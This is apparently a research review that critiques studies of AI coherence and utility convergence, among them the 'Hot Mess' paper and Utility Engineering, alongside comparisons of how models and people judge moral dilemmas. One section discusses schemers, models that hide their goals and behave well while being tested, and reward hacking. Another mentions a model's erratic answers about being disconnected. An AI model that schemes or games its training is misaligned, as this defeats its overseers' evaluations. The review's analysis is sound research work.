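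In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis. The abstract stresses that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM counts most of the experiments as showing no change or an improvement with size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence falls with size on four of five groups of questions and rises slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in the paper's summary of scale show a strong rise. But those two are the survey and the imitation experiment, and the only setting that tests language models has mixed results. The evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less erratic, but it doesn't support a general rise in incoherence with scale.

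### Consistent answers and consistent preferences

Measuring error-incoherence means comparing repeated attempts at one task with a right answer, whereas preference coherence concerns choices between different pairs of outcomes, where no choice has to be right. A model can repeat the same preference cycle every time, and choices that vary from trial to trial can still fit a single ranking with some noise.

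The questions about attitudes show that a model can answer erratically without having incoherent preferences. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The responses are very erratic if the model is trying to give the desired answer, but if they express a preference, the roughly even split is just a tie, which need not contradict any of the model's other choices.

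In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's co-authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The co-author also listed two kinds of coherence that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still calls the measure "incoherence", while a later version uses "error-incoherence".

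That second omission matters for questions about goals. If a model adopted a different wrong goal at the start of each run and pursued it competently to the end, its results would vary from run to run, so the measure would class most of its error as random. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper in the comments, doubts that such a model would be stable, because a model that loses track of its goal between runs could also lose track of it partway through one. That is plausible, but testing it would require analyzing individual runs.

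A model with a stable ranking of outcomes can also work erratically, because choosing an outcome and reaching it require different abilities. Suppose a model always prefers a program that passes its tests to one that fails them. Expressing that preference in a forced choice takes one step, but repairing a broken program takes 100. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete only about 37 per cent of its repairs. The others will fail in different places, even though its preference is the same in every run.

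### Wrong aims and ordinary mistakes

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They therefore want researchers to worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and about reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended. Their own experiments don't measure either problem, because the tasks have clear right answers.

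Bias is also a poor measure of whether a model has a wrong aim. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time, even though the error doesn't come from any goal. RobertM makes this point about the imitation experiment, where the smallest models get stuck because they lack the ability to continue, and their failure shows up as bias.

His sharpest example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is at least 99.9 per cent, and he asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to his own. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal would vary across runs and over time. But the example is reassuring because the bias is tiny. A model with a thousand times the bias and variance would have the same error-incoherence and far more consistent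 error, so judging the danger requires knowing the amounts as well as the ratio.

Another commenter objected that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent, for example, it is best to be unpredictable, and the resulting losses would look like random failures. This limits where researchers can use the measure, but it doesn't affect exam questions or software tests, where acting at random has no such advantage.

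RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away schemers, models that hide their goals and behave well while people are testing them. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which the measure counts as bias. That is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but during a test it might make only ordinary, varied mistakes, and its error-incoherence would then be high.

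### From coherent answers to coherent action

The results weaken the inference that a model with coherent preferences will steadily pursue goals. Mazeika and colleagues tested only short answers, not long tasks. Hägele and colleagues find that failures become less repeatable as tasks get longer, and long tasks are where a model would need to keep pursuing the same goal. We therefore can't infer much from a large model's high preference coherence about how reliably it would act on those preferences over hundreds of steps.

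Erratic failures don't show that a model has no aim. A traveller who gets lost in a different street on every trip may still be heading for the same station. Johnston, who is sympathetic to the paper, calls it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable systems will be confused rather than scheming. Companies are training models to work reliably on long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein expects this to reduce the total number of errors, but he sees no comparable effort to change the mix of systematic and random ones.

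A more direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could fit a model's utilities, give it long tasks whose possible mistakes lead to different outcomes, and check whether its mistakes tend to lead to the outcomes it ranks highly.

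## Comparing utilities across developers

Preference coherence can be measured in a single model, but testing for value convergence requires comparing the preferences of different models. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they had already fitted to models' forced choices, and report that more capable models have more similar utilities, even across developers. But more consistent answers, a better grasp of obvious choices and similar training methods could each produce some or all of this trend.

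### Two measures of similarity

Each model has a list of 500 mean utilities, one for each outcome. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ² )

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the two models' utilities for outcome i. Suppose one model gives the library, the park and the clinic utilities of 1, 0 and −1. A model with utilities of 0, 1 and −1 also ranks the clinic last but swaps the other two, and its similarity to the first model is 0.5. A model with the reverse ranking (−1, 0 and 1) has a similarity of −1.

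Cosine similarity depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Adding ten to every utility in the two opposite rankings would raise their similarity from −1 to 0.99, although the rankings would still be opposite. Centring each model's utilities on zero removes this problem and makes cosine similarity equal to an ordinary correlation. Mazeika and colleagues call their similarities correlations, which suggests that they centred the utilities.

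"Utility Engineering" compares the utilities of every pair of 21 models in a grid ordered by MMLU score, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o. Utilities are more similar among the stronger models. The grid shows similarity by colour, without numbers, so the trend is visible but the exact figure for each pair is not. The models in the grid come from Alibaba, Meta, Google and OpenAI. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, the study's only models from Anthropic and xAI.

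Mazeika and colleagues also group each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score. For each outcome, they calculate the standard deviation of the group's utilities, then average these standard deviations over all outcomes. This average falls as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −0.976, stronger than any they report for coherence.

That figure overstates how regular the trend is. Adjacent groups on the scale share most of their members, so the graph smooths out differences between individual models, as a moving average would. A set of 21 models contains only four non-overlapping groups of five.

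A falling spread is also not independent evidence, because it measures the same change as the rising similarity in the grid. If each model's utilities have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the average variance within a group is exactly 1 − r, where r is the average correlation between its members. For example, five models with an average correlation of 0.8 would have an average variance of 0.2.

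### The shared-data hypothesis

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data drives the convergence. They suggest that large models' evaluations may become similar, just as their internal descriptions of the world tend to. They do not test this hypothesis.

Overlapping training data would explain why models are similar, but not why the similarity grows with capability, because small models also learn from large collections of web text. The hypothesis must also assume something else, such as that larger models learn more of what the texts have in common. This is plausible, but similarity could also rise with MMLU scores for other reasons. The alternatives considered here are inferences from the study's design, not published findings, and *Utility Engineering* doesn't control for any of them.

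### How noise hides similarity

If a model answers erratically, its fitted utilities contain random error, which lowers their correlation with any other model's utilities. A standard formula from psychological testing describes this effect, called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same model's utilities. It is 1 if a new set of answers always gives the same utilities, and 0 if the new utilities are unrelated to the old ones.

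Suppose that every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.8, and that weak models have a reliability of 0.4 and strong ones 0.95. The formula gives these results:

| Pair | Calculation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.4) | 0.32 |
| One weak and one strong | 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.95) | 0.49 |
| Two strong models | 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.95) | 0.76 |

A grid comparing these models in order of capability would show greater similarity among the stronger models, even though no model's underlying preferences had moved closer to another's. Rising preference coherence can therefore look like value convergence.

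If weak and strong models differ only in noise, a weak model should agree more with a strong model than with another weak one. Wang and colleagues found that weaker models tended to agree more with one another about which jobs to do. Noise alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so the weak and strong models in their study probably have different preferences, or the weak ones make the same kinds of mistakes.

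Researchers could also measure reliability directly, by collecting a second set of answers from each model and fitting the utilities again. They could then estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.8 if both reliabilities are 0.4, but only 0.36 if both are 0.9. In the second case, the weak models really would have different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues ran their robustness checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, not on the weakest models, where noise matters most.

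The correction assumes that errors in different models are unrelated, but two weak models might both lean towards options with familiar words, which would raise their correlation. A weak model's answers may also be erratic because it has no settled preferences, rather than because noise obscures them. In that case, the stronger models would have acquired shared preferences that the weaker ones lack, which would be a real change but a different one from models with distinct values coming to agree.

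### Agreement about obvious outcomes

Many of the 500 outcomes are plainly good or bad. Almost anyone would prefer a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact, or $500,000 to $10, so when two models share these preferences, their agreement shows little more than that they understood the sentences. Weaker models misunderstand more, so agreement would rise with comprehension even if the models had nothing in common on disputed questions.

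Outcomes that are obviously good or bad could account for most of a high correlation between models' utilities. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in each model's utilities comes from how obviously good or bad the outcomes are, and the models' views on everything else are unrelated. Their utilities would still have a correlation of 0.8.

Better factual knowledge could also make models' utilities more similar, even if each model cared about the same things as before. A model's utilities depend partly on its beliefs about the present state of the world, though Mazeika and colleagues report little distortion from this in practice. If stronger models have more accurate beliefs, those beliefs will also be more alike.

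Researchers could test the comprehension objection using outcomes that people disagree about. The list includes some candidates, such as a US carbon tax, a large rise in interest rates and Japanese citizenship for AIs. Researchers could give the same forced choices to people with varied views, then keep the outcomes on which those people disagree. They would need to check that the weaker models understand these outcomes, perhaps by asking about their likely effects.

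Better comprehension would be enough to explain the result if similarity rises with capability only on the outcomes that people agree about, but it can't be the whole explanation if similarity also rises on contested outcomes after a correction for noise. The utilities of contested outcomes may lie close together, in which case researchers would need more answers per pair to measure them reliably.

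*Utility Engineering* comes closest to comparing utilities across developers in its analysis of 150 US policy proposals on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to models' choices between the proposals, and do the same for more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. They then plot the utilities along the two dimensions on which they vary most, which capture about 83 per cent of the variance. Most of the language models are close together on the plot, while the politicians are widely spread.

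This is some evidence that the models agree on contested questions too, but it doesn't show that the agreement grows with capability. The comparison with politicians may also make the models look more alike than they are. Llama 3.3 70B simulated all the politicians and could have exaggerated their differences. And a chart drawn to fit people with strongly opposed views will make smaller differences between models hard to see.

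The simulated politicians are some evidence against a strong form of the comprehension objection. The utilities of the simulated Sanders and Trump are only weakly correlated, although the underlying model understands the options equally well in both roles. The example prompt for that comparison offers general outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness, and no policies. If the other outcomes were similarly general, understanding them is not enough to produce a high correlation.

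### Release dates and training methods

A model's MMLU score also partly reflects when and how its developer trained it. Stronger models from rival companies may resemble one another because the companies had adopted similar post-training methods by the time they trained these models.

Release date probably explains little of the trend in this grid. Eighteen of the 21 models date from 2024. The three from 2023, two Llama 2 models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are all in the lower half, but so are many small models from 2024. The stronger models also don't have more pairs from the same developer. Four of the 15 pairs among the six lowest-scoring models share a developer, as do four of the 15 among the six highest-scoring models.

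Differences in training method are harder to rule out, but the study includes models that would allow better comparisons. The grid has seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Comparing each of them with GPT-4o would show whether similarity rises with size when release date and developer stay the same. Comparing Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4o would hold size constant and vary the generation. Mazeika and colleagues report neither comparison separately.

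A later study, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), separates model size from release date on a different task. It compares the sentences that language models pick out in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Agreement between models rises with both size and recency, but more with recency. The agreement score is 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. The smallest models score 0.041 with one another, about the same as human readers.

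The comparison with readers also bears on the comprehension objection. Models' agreement with readers rises almost as fast as their agreement with one another, but it stops at the level of agreement between two readers, while agreement between models keeps rising to about 4.4 times that level. Better comprehension of what readers find important would not by itself explain this further rise. But choosing sentences to highlight is not a choice between outcomes, so the study can show only that recency is worth controlling for in research on values.

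### The AI Values Dashboard

*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to much newer models. The models choose between prominent people, companies or countries instead of hypothetical events. These options are more contested, since people disagree about which politicians to trust or which countries should have more influence.

As of June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* showed rankings for four models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the list of people. The questions differ between the three lists:

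- For people, the model says whom it would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more.
- For companies, it says which it would work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome, and which it trusts to be a force for good.
- For countries, the questions cover only influence and trust.

The model answers each question twice for every pair, once in each order, with its reasoning mode switched off. Unlike the models in *Utility Engineering*, it gives a brief reason before choosing. The Center for AI Safety then turns the choices into Elo scores with a Bradley–Terry model, as Wang and colleagues do.

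Refusals and unreadable answers don't count towards the scores. This could distort comparisons between models, because if two models refuse different questions, their rankings will be based on different pairs. Refusals can also reveal preferences. Slama and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse donation requests for entities they ranked lower.

Phan and colleagues report "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". The models favour some people, companies and countries over others, but this finding doesn't measure how far the models agree with each other. The dashboard has a separate ranking for each model and compares particular pairs of entities, but its method doesn't include an overall similarity score. It also doesn't include a range of weaker models, so it can't show whether agreement rises with capability.

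In a simpler demonstration by CivAI, a US non-profit, 20 models choose their favourite person from a list of Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. In ten test runs described in The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 always picked Elon Musk, who heads the company that made them, but the older Grok 3 preferred Gandhi.

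The agreement on Gandhi is weak evidence of shared values, because the other four options were all heads of AI companies and a model could choose him just to avoid favouring one of them. The Grok result is more informative because it shows that newer models from one developer don't always become more like everyone else's. On this question, the newer Grok models moved away from the answer that most others gave. Grok 4.1 Fast's stated reason was that Musk had founded xAI, but a model's explanation doesn't establish where the preference came from.

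The dashboard's data could support a better test of agreement. The files on people give a confidence interval for each score, which researchers could use to estimate the reliability of a model's ranking and correct for noise. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 200 points and a typical standard error of 50, the reliability is 1 − 50²/200², or about 0.94. The site's rankings of sports and Pokémon could serve as a comparison. If models agree about Pokémon as closely as they agree about countries, their agreement about countries may come more from what is popular in their training text than from a shared view of which countries deserve influence.

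## Moral dilemmas on which models agree and people do not

Few of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are contested, but moral dilemmas often divide people. Researchers can therefore use dilemmas to compare agreement among models with agreement among people. The result depends heavily on how the researchers score agreement.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a man was wrong to skip his brother's wedding, and 55 say he wasn't while 45 say he was. If ten models all say he wasn't, their majority accuracy is 100 per cent, because each gave the majority answer. But their distribution of answers is 45 percentage points away from the human one, because 100 per cent of the models say he wasn't wrong, compared with 55 per cent of people.

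On a question like this, a group of models cannot do well on both scores. A large group that reproduced the human split would have majority accuracy of only 55 per cent. Two people drawn at random from a population with this split would give the same answer 50.5 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while any two of the ten models always agree.

### Repeated answers from one model

To compare a single model with a crowd, researchers often put the same dilemma to it many times and treat the answers as a distribution. But those answers all come from the same parameters, as if one person had filled in a survey 100 times. Their spread also depends on the temperature setting. If a model answers with a single letter and picks option A with probability p at temperature 1, its probability of picking A at temperature T is

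p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

If p is 0.6, the model picks A 69 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 55 per cent at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, it picks A almost every time. Setting the temperature to 2 would make the model's answers match the split over the wedding exactly, without adding any information about what people think.

At temperature 1, models' answers usually vary much less than people's. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, reports the variability of each model's repeated answers as a percentage of the variability among human participants: 72 per cent for GPT-5.2, 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 per cent for Gemma 4 and 10 per cent for Claude Opus. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), post-trained models' answers also vary less than people's. Base models' answers vary more, which suggests that post-training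 reduces variation, but many of the base models' answers are invalid.

As early as 2023, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* described a "correct answer" effect, in which GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to some contested questions in at least 99 per cent of runs.

### Verdicts on divided dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model reworded the posts to make them harder to recognise from training data. The dilemmas had an average of 32 human verdicts each, and each of ten models gave as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had. The study measured the gap between the percentage of people and the percentage of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

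The models match people well when at least 90 per cent of people agree. The gap, shown in the table in percentage points, widens as people disagree more. The two rows marked "calculated" are based on the assumption that dilemmas are spread evenly across the levels of consensus, which is roughly true of this dataset.

| Source of the verdicts | Most divided dilemmas | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 34 | 25 |
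| Mixed panel of models | about 30 | 22 |
| Always the majority verdict (calculated) | 45 | 25 |
| Always an even split (calculated) | 5 | 25 |

The overall average is therefore not very informative. The GPT models score no better than a program that always gives the majority verdict, or one that always splits its verdicts 50–50. The results by level of consensus are much better evidence. On the most divided dilemmas, models often settle on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Telling them to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders doesn't help, as the average gap is still 27 to 29 points.

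Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common account for 81.6 per cent of mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2 per cent in people's. Autonomy makes up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Nine of the top ten values are the same for both groups, so the models mostly give reasons that are common among people and rarely give less common ones.

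Part of this difference may come from comparing many people with a few models, since one person who wrote 32 explanations would probably repeat themselves too. But the models come from six families, and combining their explanations should have widened the range if the families had very different priorities.

When Russo and colleagues give a model a different set of values to consider for each answer, drawn from the human explanations, the average gap falls to 8 points. On the most divided dilemmas it falls to 5, but a model that simply split its answers evenly would do as well. The overall improvement is more impressive because the model must split its answers on divisive dilemmas and still agree with people on clear ones.

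A model that gives a narrow set of reasons in an answer may be able to produce others. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider. The lists from three leading models cover 84 to 89 per cent of the content of philosophers' lists, while the models' ordinary answers cover only 68 to 72 per cent. Another language model judged the matches, and a list has more room for minor points than an answer. Still, the result suggests that answers are narrow partly because models leave out considerations they could list.

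### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found a much smaller gap between agreement among models and agreement among people. They selected 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an older dataset of moral judgements, and collected labels from three people for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91.2 per cent of labels, while the human annotators agreed on 88.1 per cent. Each model matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the scenarios.

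With three annotators and two possible labels, pairwise agreement of 88.1 per cent means that all three agreed on about 82 per cent of scenarios. So the high agreement among models comes mostly from scenarios on which the annotators also agreed. Reporting the other 18 per cent separately would show whether the models also agree where the annotators don't.

The reasons vary more than the labels. Where annotators could select several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measure the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. If one person selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. The table uses this measure for the first two rows and simple agreement for the others.

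| Type of reason | People with one another | Leading models with one another | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main fault in an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a justice judgement | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The leading models' reasons are more like one another's than people's are, especially when they can choose several principles. People's reasons overlap little with the models', but much of this is because people disagree among themselves. On duties and excuses, for example, the overlap is 0.235 between people and models and only 0.265 among people.

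People and models differ more systematically in how they classify excuses. In one scenario, someone says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models reject the excuse, but two of the three annotators call it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model calls it morally wrong. Across all such scenarios, the leading models choose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time, whereas people's most common choice is "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent. The models seem to judge the wrongdoing in the scenario rather than whether the excuse is relevant to the duty.

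### How far people agree depends on the questions

Machidon and colleagues chose short, clear scenarios and drew their annotators from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. A more varied group or harder questions would probably have produced less agreement. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on the better action in only 65 to 69 per cent of 100 everyday dilemmas. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), all the annotators gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question about reporting in 61 per cent of cases.

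The 91.2 per cent agreement among leading models would seem remarkably high compared with annotators who agree 65 per cent of the time, but it is only slightly higher than 88.1 per cent agreement among people. Neither comparison is fair unless the models and people answer the same questions, because models may also agree less on harder dilemmas.

### Near-identical totals

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make the most striking claim of agreement among models in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 write possible actions for each. Each action expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, power or benevolence. The researchers turned the actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models, five from US companies and five from Chinese ones, answered the questions, as did 47 US residents.

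Huang and colleagues count how often each respondent chooses each of ten values and correlate these totals between respondents. The correlation is between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, and ranges from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people. They describe the models' result as "near-perfect cross-model consistency in scenario-based decisions", but totals can match when decisions differ. Suppose two dilemmas both offer a choice between security and benevolence. If one model chooses security in the first and benevolence in the second, and another does the opposite, they disagree on both dilemmas but have identical totals.

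The human figures also contain more noise. Each person answered about 107 questions, so chance alone would shift the share of choices for a typical value by about 3 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a model that answered all 15,000. If a person's underlying shares also varied by about 3 points from value to value, two people with identical preferences would have an average correlation of only about 0.5. When questions were repeated, people gave the same answer only 69.4 per cent of the time. Some of the variation therefore comes from noise, though noise is unlikely to explain the most negative correlations.

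The average totals for the 47 people correlate with the models' average at 0.99, so the models favour the same values as people do on average, even though individuals differ. However, the correlation does not measure how strong those preferences are. It would be perfect, for example, if people chose benevolence 2 points more often than chance and power 2 points less often, while a model chose benevolence 10 points more often and power 10 points less often. Huang and colleagues report that the models' preferences are stronger than people's.

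The way the options are written could also cause some of this agreement. One dilemma concerns a father who plans to take his young son to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans and proposing a meeting to clarify the parents' agreement. Many people, whatever their values, would choose the meeting because it is sensible advice. If actions written to express power are often heavy-handed, both people and models will avoid them, and their totals will look alike.

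### Declared values and choices

Huang and colleagues also gave the models and people a standard questionnaire, which asks respondents how well each of 40 short descriptions of a person's values matches them. These declared values only weakly predict choices in the dilemmas. Their correlation with how often respondents chose each value is 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so they account for about 10 and 17 per cent of the variation. With only ten values, this difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

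Huang and colleagues call the values expressed in the dilemmas "enacted", but these are still stated preferences, because nobody had to carry out the chosen action. The gap is between what respondents say about themselves in the questionnaire and what they say about somebody else's problem in the dilemmas. A person who values benevolence may still think that a stranger should stand firm.

Models also agree somewhat less on the questionnaire than on the dilemma totals. On the questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models, while every pair without Gemini is above 0.85. Gemini describes its values differently from the other models, so it would look like an outlier on the questionnaire alone, but its dilemma totals are almost the same as theirs.

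### Trolleys, a stolen drug and a lifeboat

Comparing models case by case shows where they disagree. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put several classic dilemmas to models from eight developers, and pressed those that avoided a decision to make one:

- A runaway trolley will kill five people unless the model pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person.
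- In the footbridge version, the model can stop the trolley only by pushing a person in front of it.
- Heinz can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug he can't afford.
- A lifeboat has room for eight of nine people, and the model must choose whom to leave behind.

| Model | Pull the lever? | Push the person? | Steal the drug? | Left out of the lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Grandmother |
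| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No | Yes | Artist |
| Perplexity Sonar | Yes | No | Yes | Artist |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No | Yes | Sailor |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Artist |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Declined | Declined | Yes | Grandmother |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | No | Yes | Artist |
| Grok 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Grandmother |

All eight models approve of Heinz's theft, but the story makes that answer easier to give because the seller charges an extreme price and Heinz has no lawful alternative. Most models would pull the lever but not push the person, which is also a common pattern in people's answers. Only Gemini would do both, because the numbers of lives are the same in both cases. In the lifeboat dilemma, only 9 of the 28 pairs of models choose the same person.

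Neuman and colleagues did not give the same prompts to people, so the study can't show whether models agree more than people do. The trolley and Heinz cases are also famous, so models may be repeating standard discussions of them. Agreement is weakest on the lifeboat case, where the models have to weigh several different people against one another.

### Disagreement on everyday dilemmas

Other case-by-case comparisons also find considerable disagreement between models. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested models on detailed conflicts from Reddit. According to MINT Lab's research review, *Language Model Moral Competence*, agreement between the models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Huang and colleagues also used Reddit dilemmas,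 so near-identical totals don't guarantee agreement on individual cases of this kind.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 generated requests that force a trade-off between two values. One asks for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. The models answered in their own words, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI models and Grok to favour efficiency.

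The researchers wrote many of these requests to push models towards one side, which makes the requests unusually divisive. The share that produced disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how often models disagree in ordinary use. But the differences between developers' models are evidence against a shared set of priorities.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tests 13 open models in six languages and finds that their moral verdicts differ substantially between languages, while their reasoning differs less. Machidon and colleagues compared people with models in English and found similar verdicts but different reasons. Agreement on verdicts therefore doesn't imply agreement on reasons, or the reverse.

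### Does agreement rise with capability?

None of the four main studies directly tests whether more capable models agree more on moral dilemmas. Huang and colleagues don't include a range of weaker models, and Neuman and colleagues leave model size out of their analysis because developers publish too little about it. Russo and colleagues measure how closely each model matches people, and the differences between their models are small. OpenAI's o1 has an average gap of 23 points, compared with 25 for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

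The best evidence that models agree more as they become more capable comes from the reasons they give in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. The three leading models' principles for everyday wrongs have an overlap of 0.687, compared with 0.566 for four smaller open models. A shared model family doesn't explain the higher overlap, because the leading models come from rival companies while the open ones are all Gemma models or descendants of them. Capability may not explain it either, since leading developers could use similar post-training.

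Within model families, size has an uneven effect on how well models match the human majority. Gemma's score rises from 78.5 per cent at 12 billion parameters to 85.9 per cent at 27 billion, but nearly all of the gain comes from utilitarian questions, where the smaller model scores close to chance. Its score on justice falls from 81 to 73 per cent. The score for GaMS, a Slovene-centred family based on Gemma, barely changes, from 79.9 to 80.0 per cent.

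Two other studies do find trends. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable models appeal more to consequences when the groups at risk differ in size, and more to duties when the groups are the same size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' preferences about driverless cars slowly get closer to the human average as the models get larger. Models that approach the same average will tend to become more alike, but how much depends on whether they differ from that average in the same ways.

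### Reliable consensus or lost variety

Models may give uniform answers because they have learned which considerations matter and apply them more steadily than people do. The 69.4 per cent repetition rate suggests that some human disagreement comes from carelessness or changes of mind, which a good adviser needn't reproduce. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations focus too much on whether models match human judgements, which may not be enough to assess their moral competence.

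When models have overlapping training data and methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time. If ten judges reach their verdicts independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 170,000. If all ten are copies of one judge, it is 30 per cent. For ten models with overlapping training, the chance is somewhere in between.

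On the other reading, uniform answers suppress legitimate moral differences. In the wedding example, 45 per cent of people think the man was wrong, yet a user who consulted all ten models would never get that verdict. Russo and colleagues think this is especially worrying because people are most likely to seek advice about ambiguous cases.

This doesn't mean that a model should match the human distribution. If a model did so by varying its verdict at random, it would tell 55 of 100 people in the man's position that they had done nothing wrong and the other 45 that they had done something wrong. Russo and colleagues suggest a better solution, setting out several moral perspectives in one reply. The lists that Zhu and Lazar collected indicate that models already have much of the knowledge this requires.

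## The Moral Machine test across 75 model configurations

Kazuhiro Takemoto's *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, released in January 2026, tests whether moral choices change with capability. Takemoto gave the same dilemmas about driverless cars to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, and measured how far each one's choices were from the average choices of people. Larger models are closer to the human average, but this doesn't establish that they are closer to one another.

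### How the crash dilemmas work

Chawla and colleagues took their car dilemmas from the Moral Machine website, where visitors choose whom to spare when a car's brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported nearly 40 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving into a barrier kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

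Most dilemmas focus on one of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or elderly, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The website also randomly varies who dies if the car stays on course, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This makes nine attributes.

Because the attributes vary randomly, researchers can isolate the effect of each one. For age, they take the share of cases in which respondents spare the young characters and subtract the share in which they spare the elderly ones. The other attributes occur about equally often on both sides, so their effects cancel out. The difference is called the average marginal component effect, or "weight" in this report. It ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning that the attribute makes no difference on average. People's weight for youth is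 0.49, which means they spare the young characters over the elderly ones about 74.5 per cent of the time.

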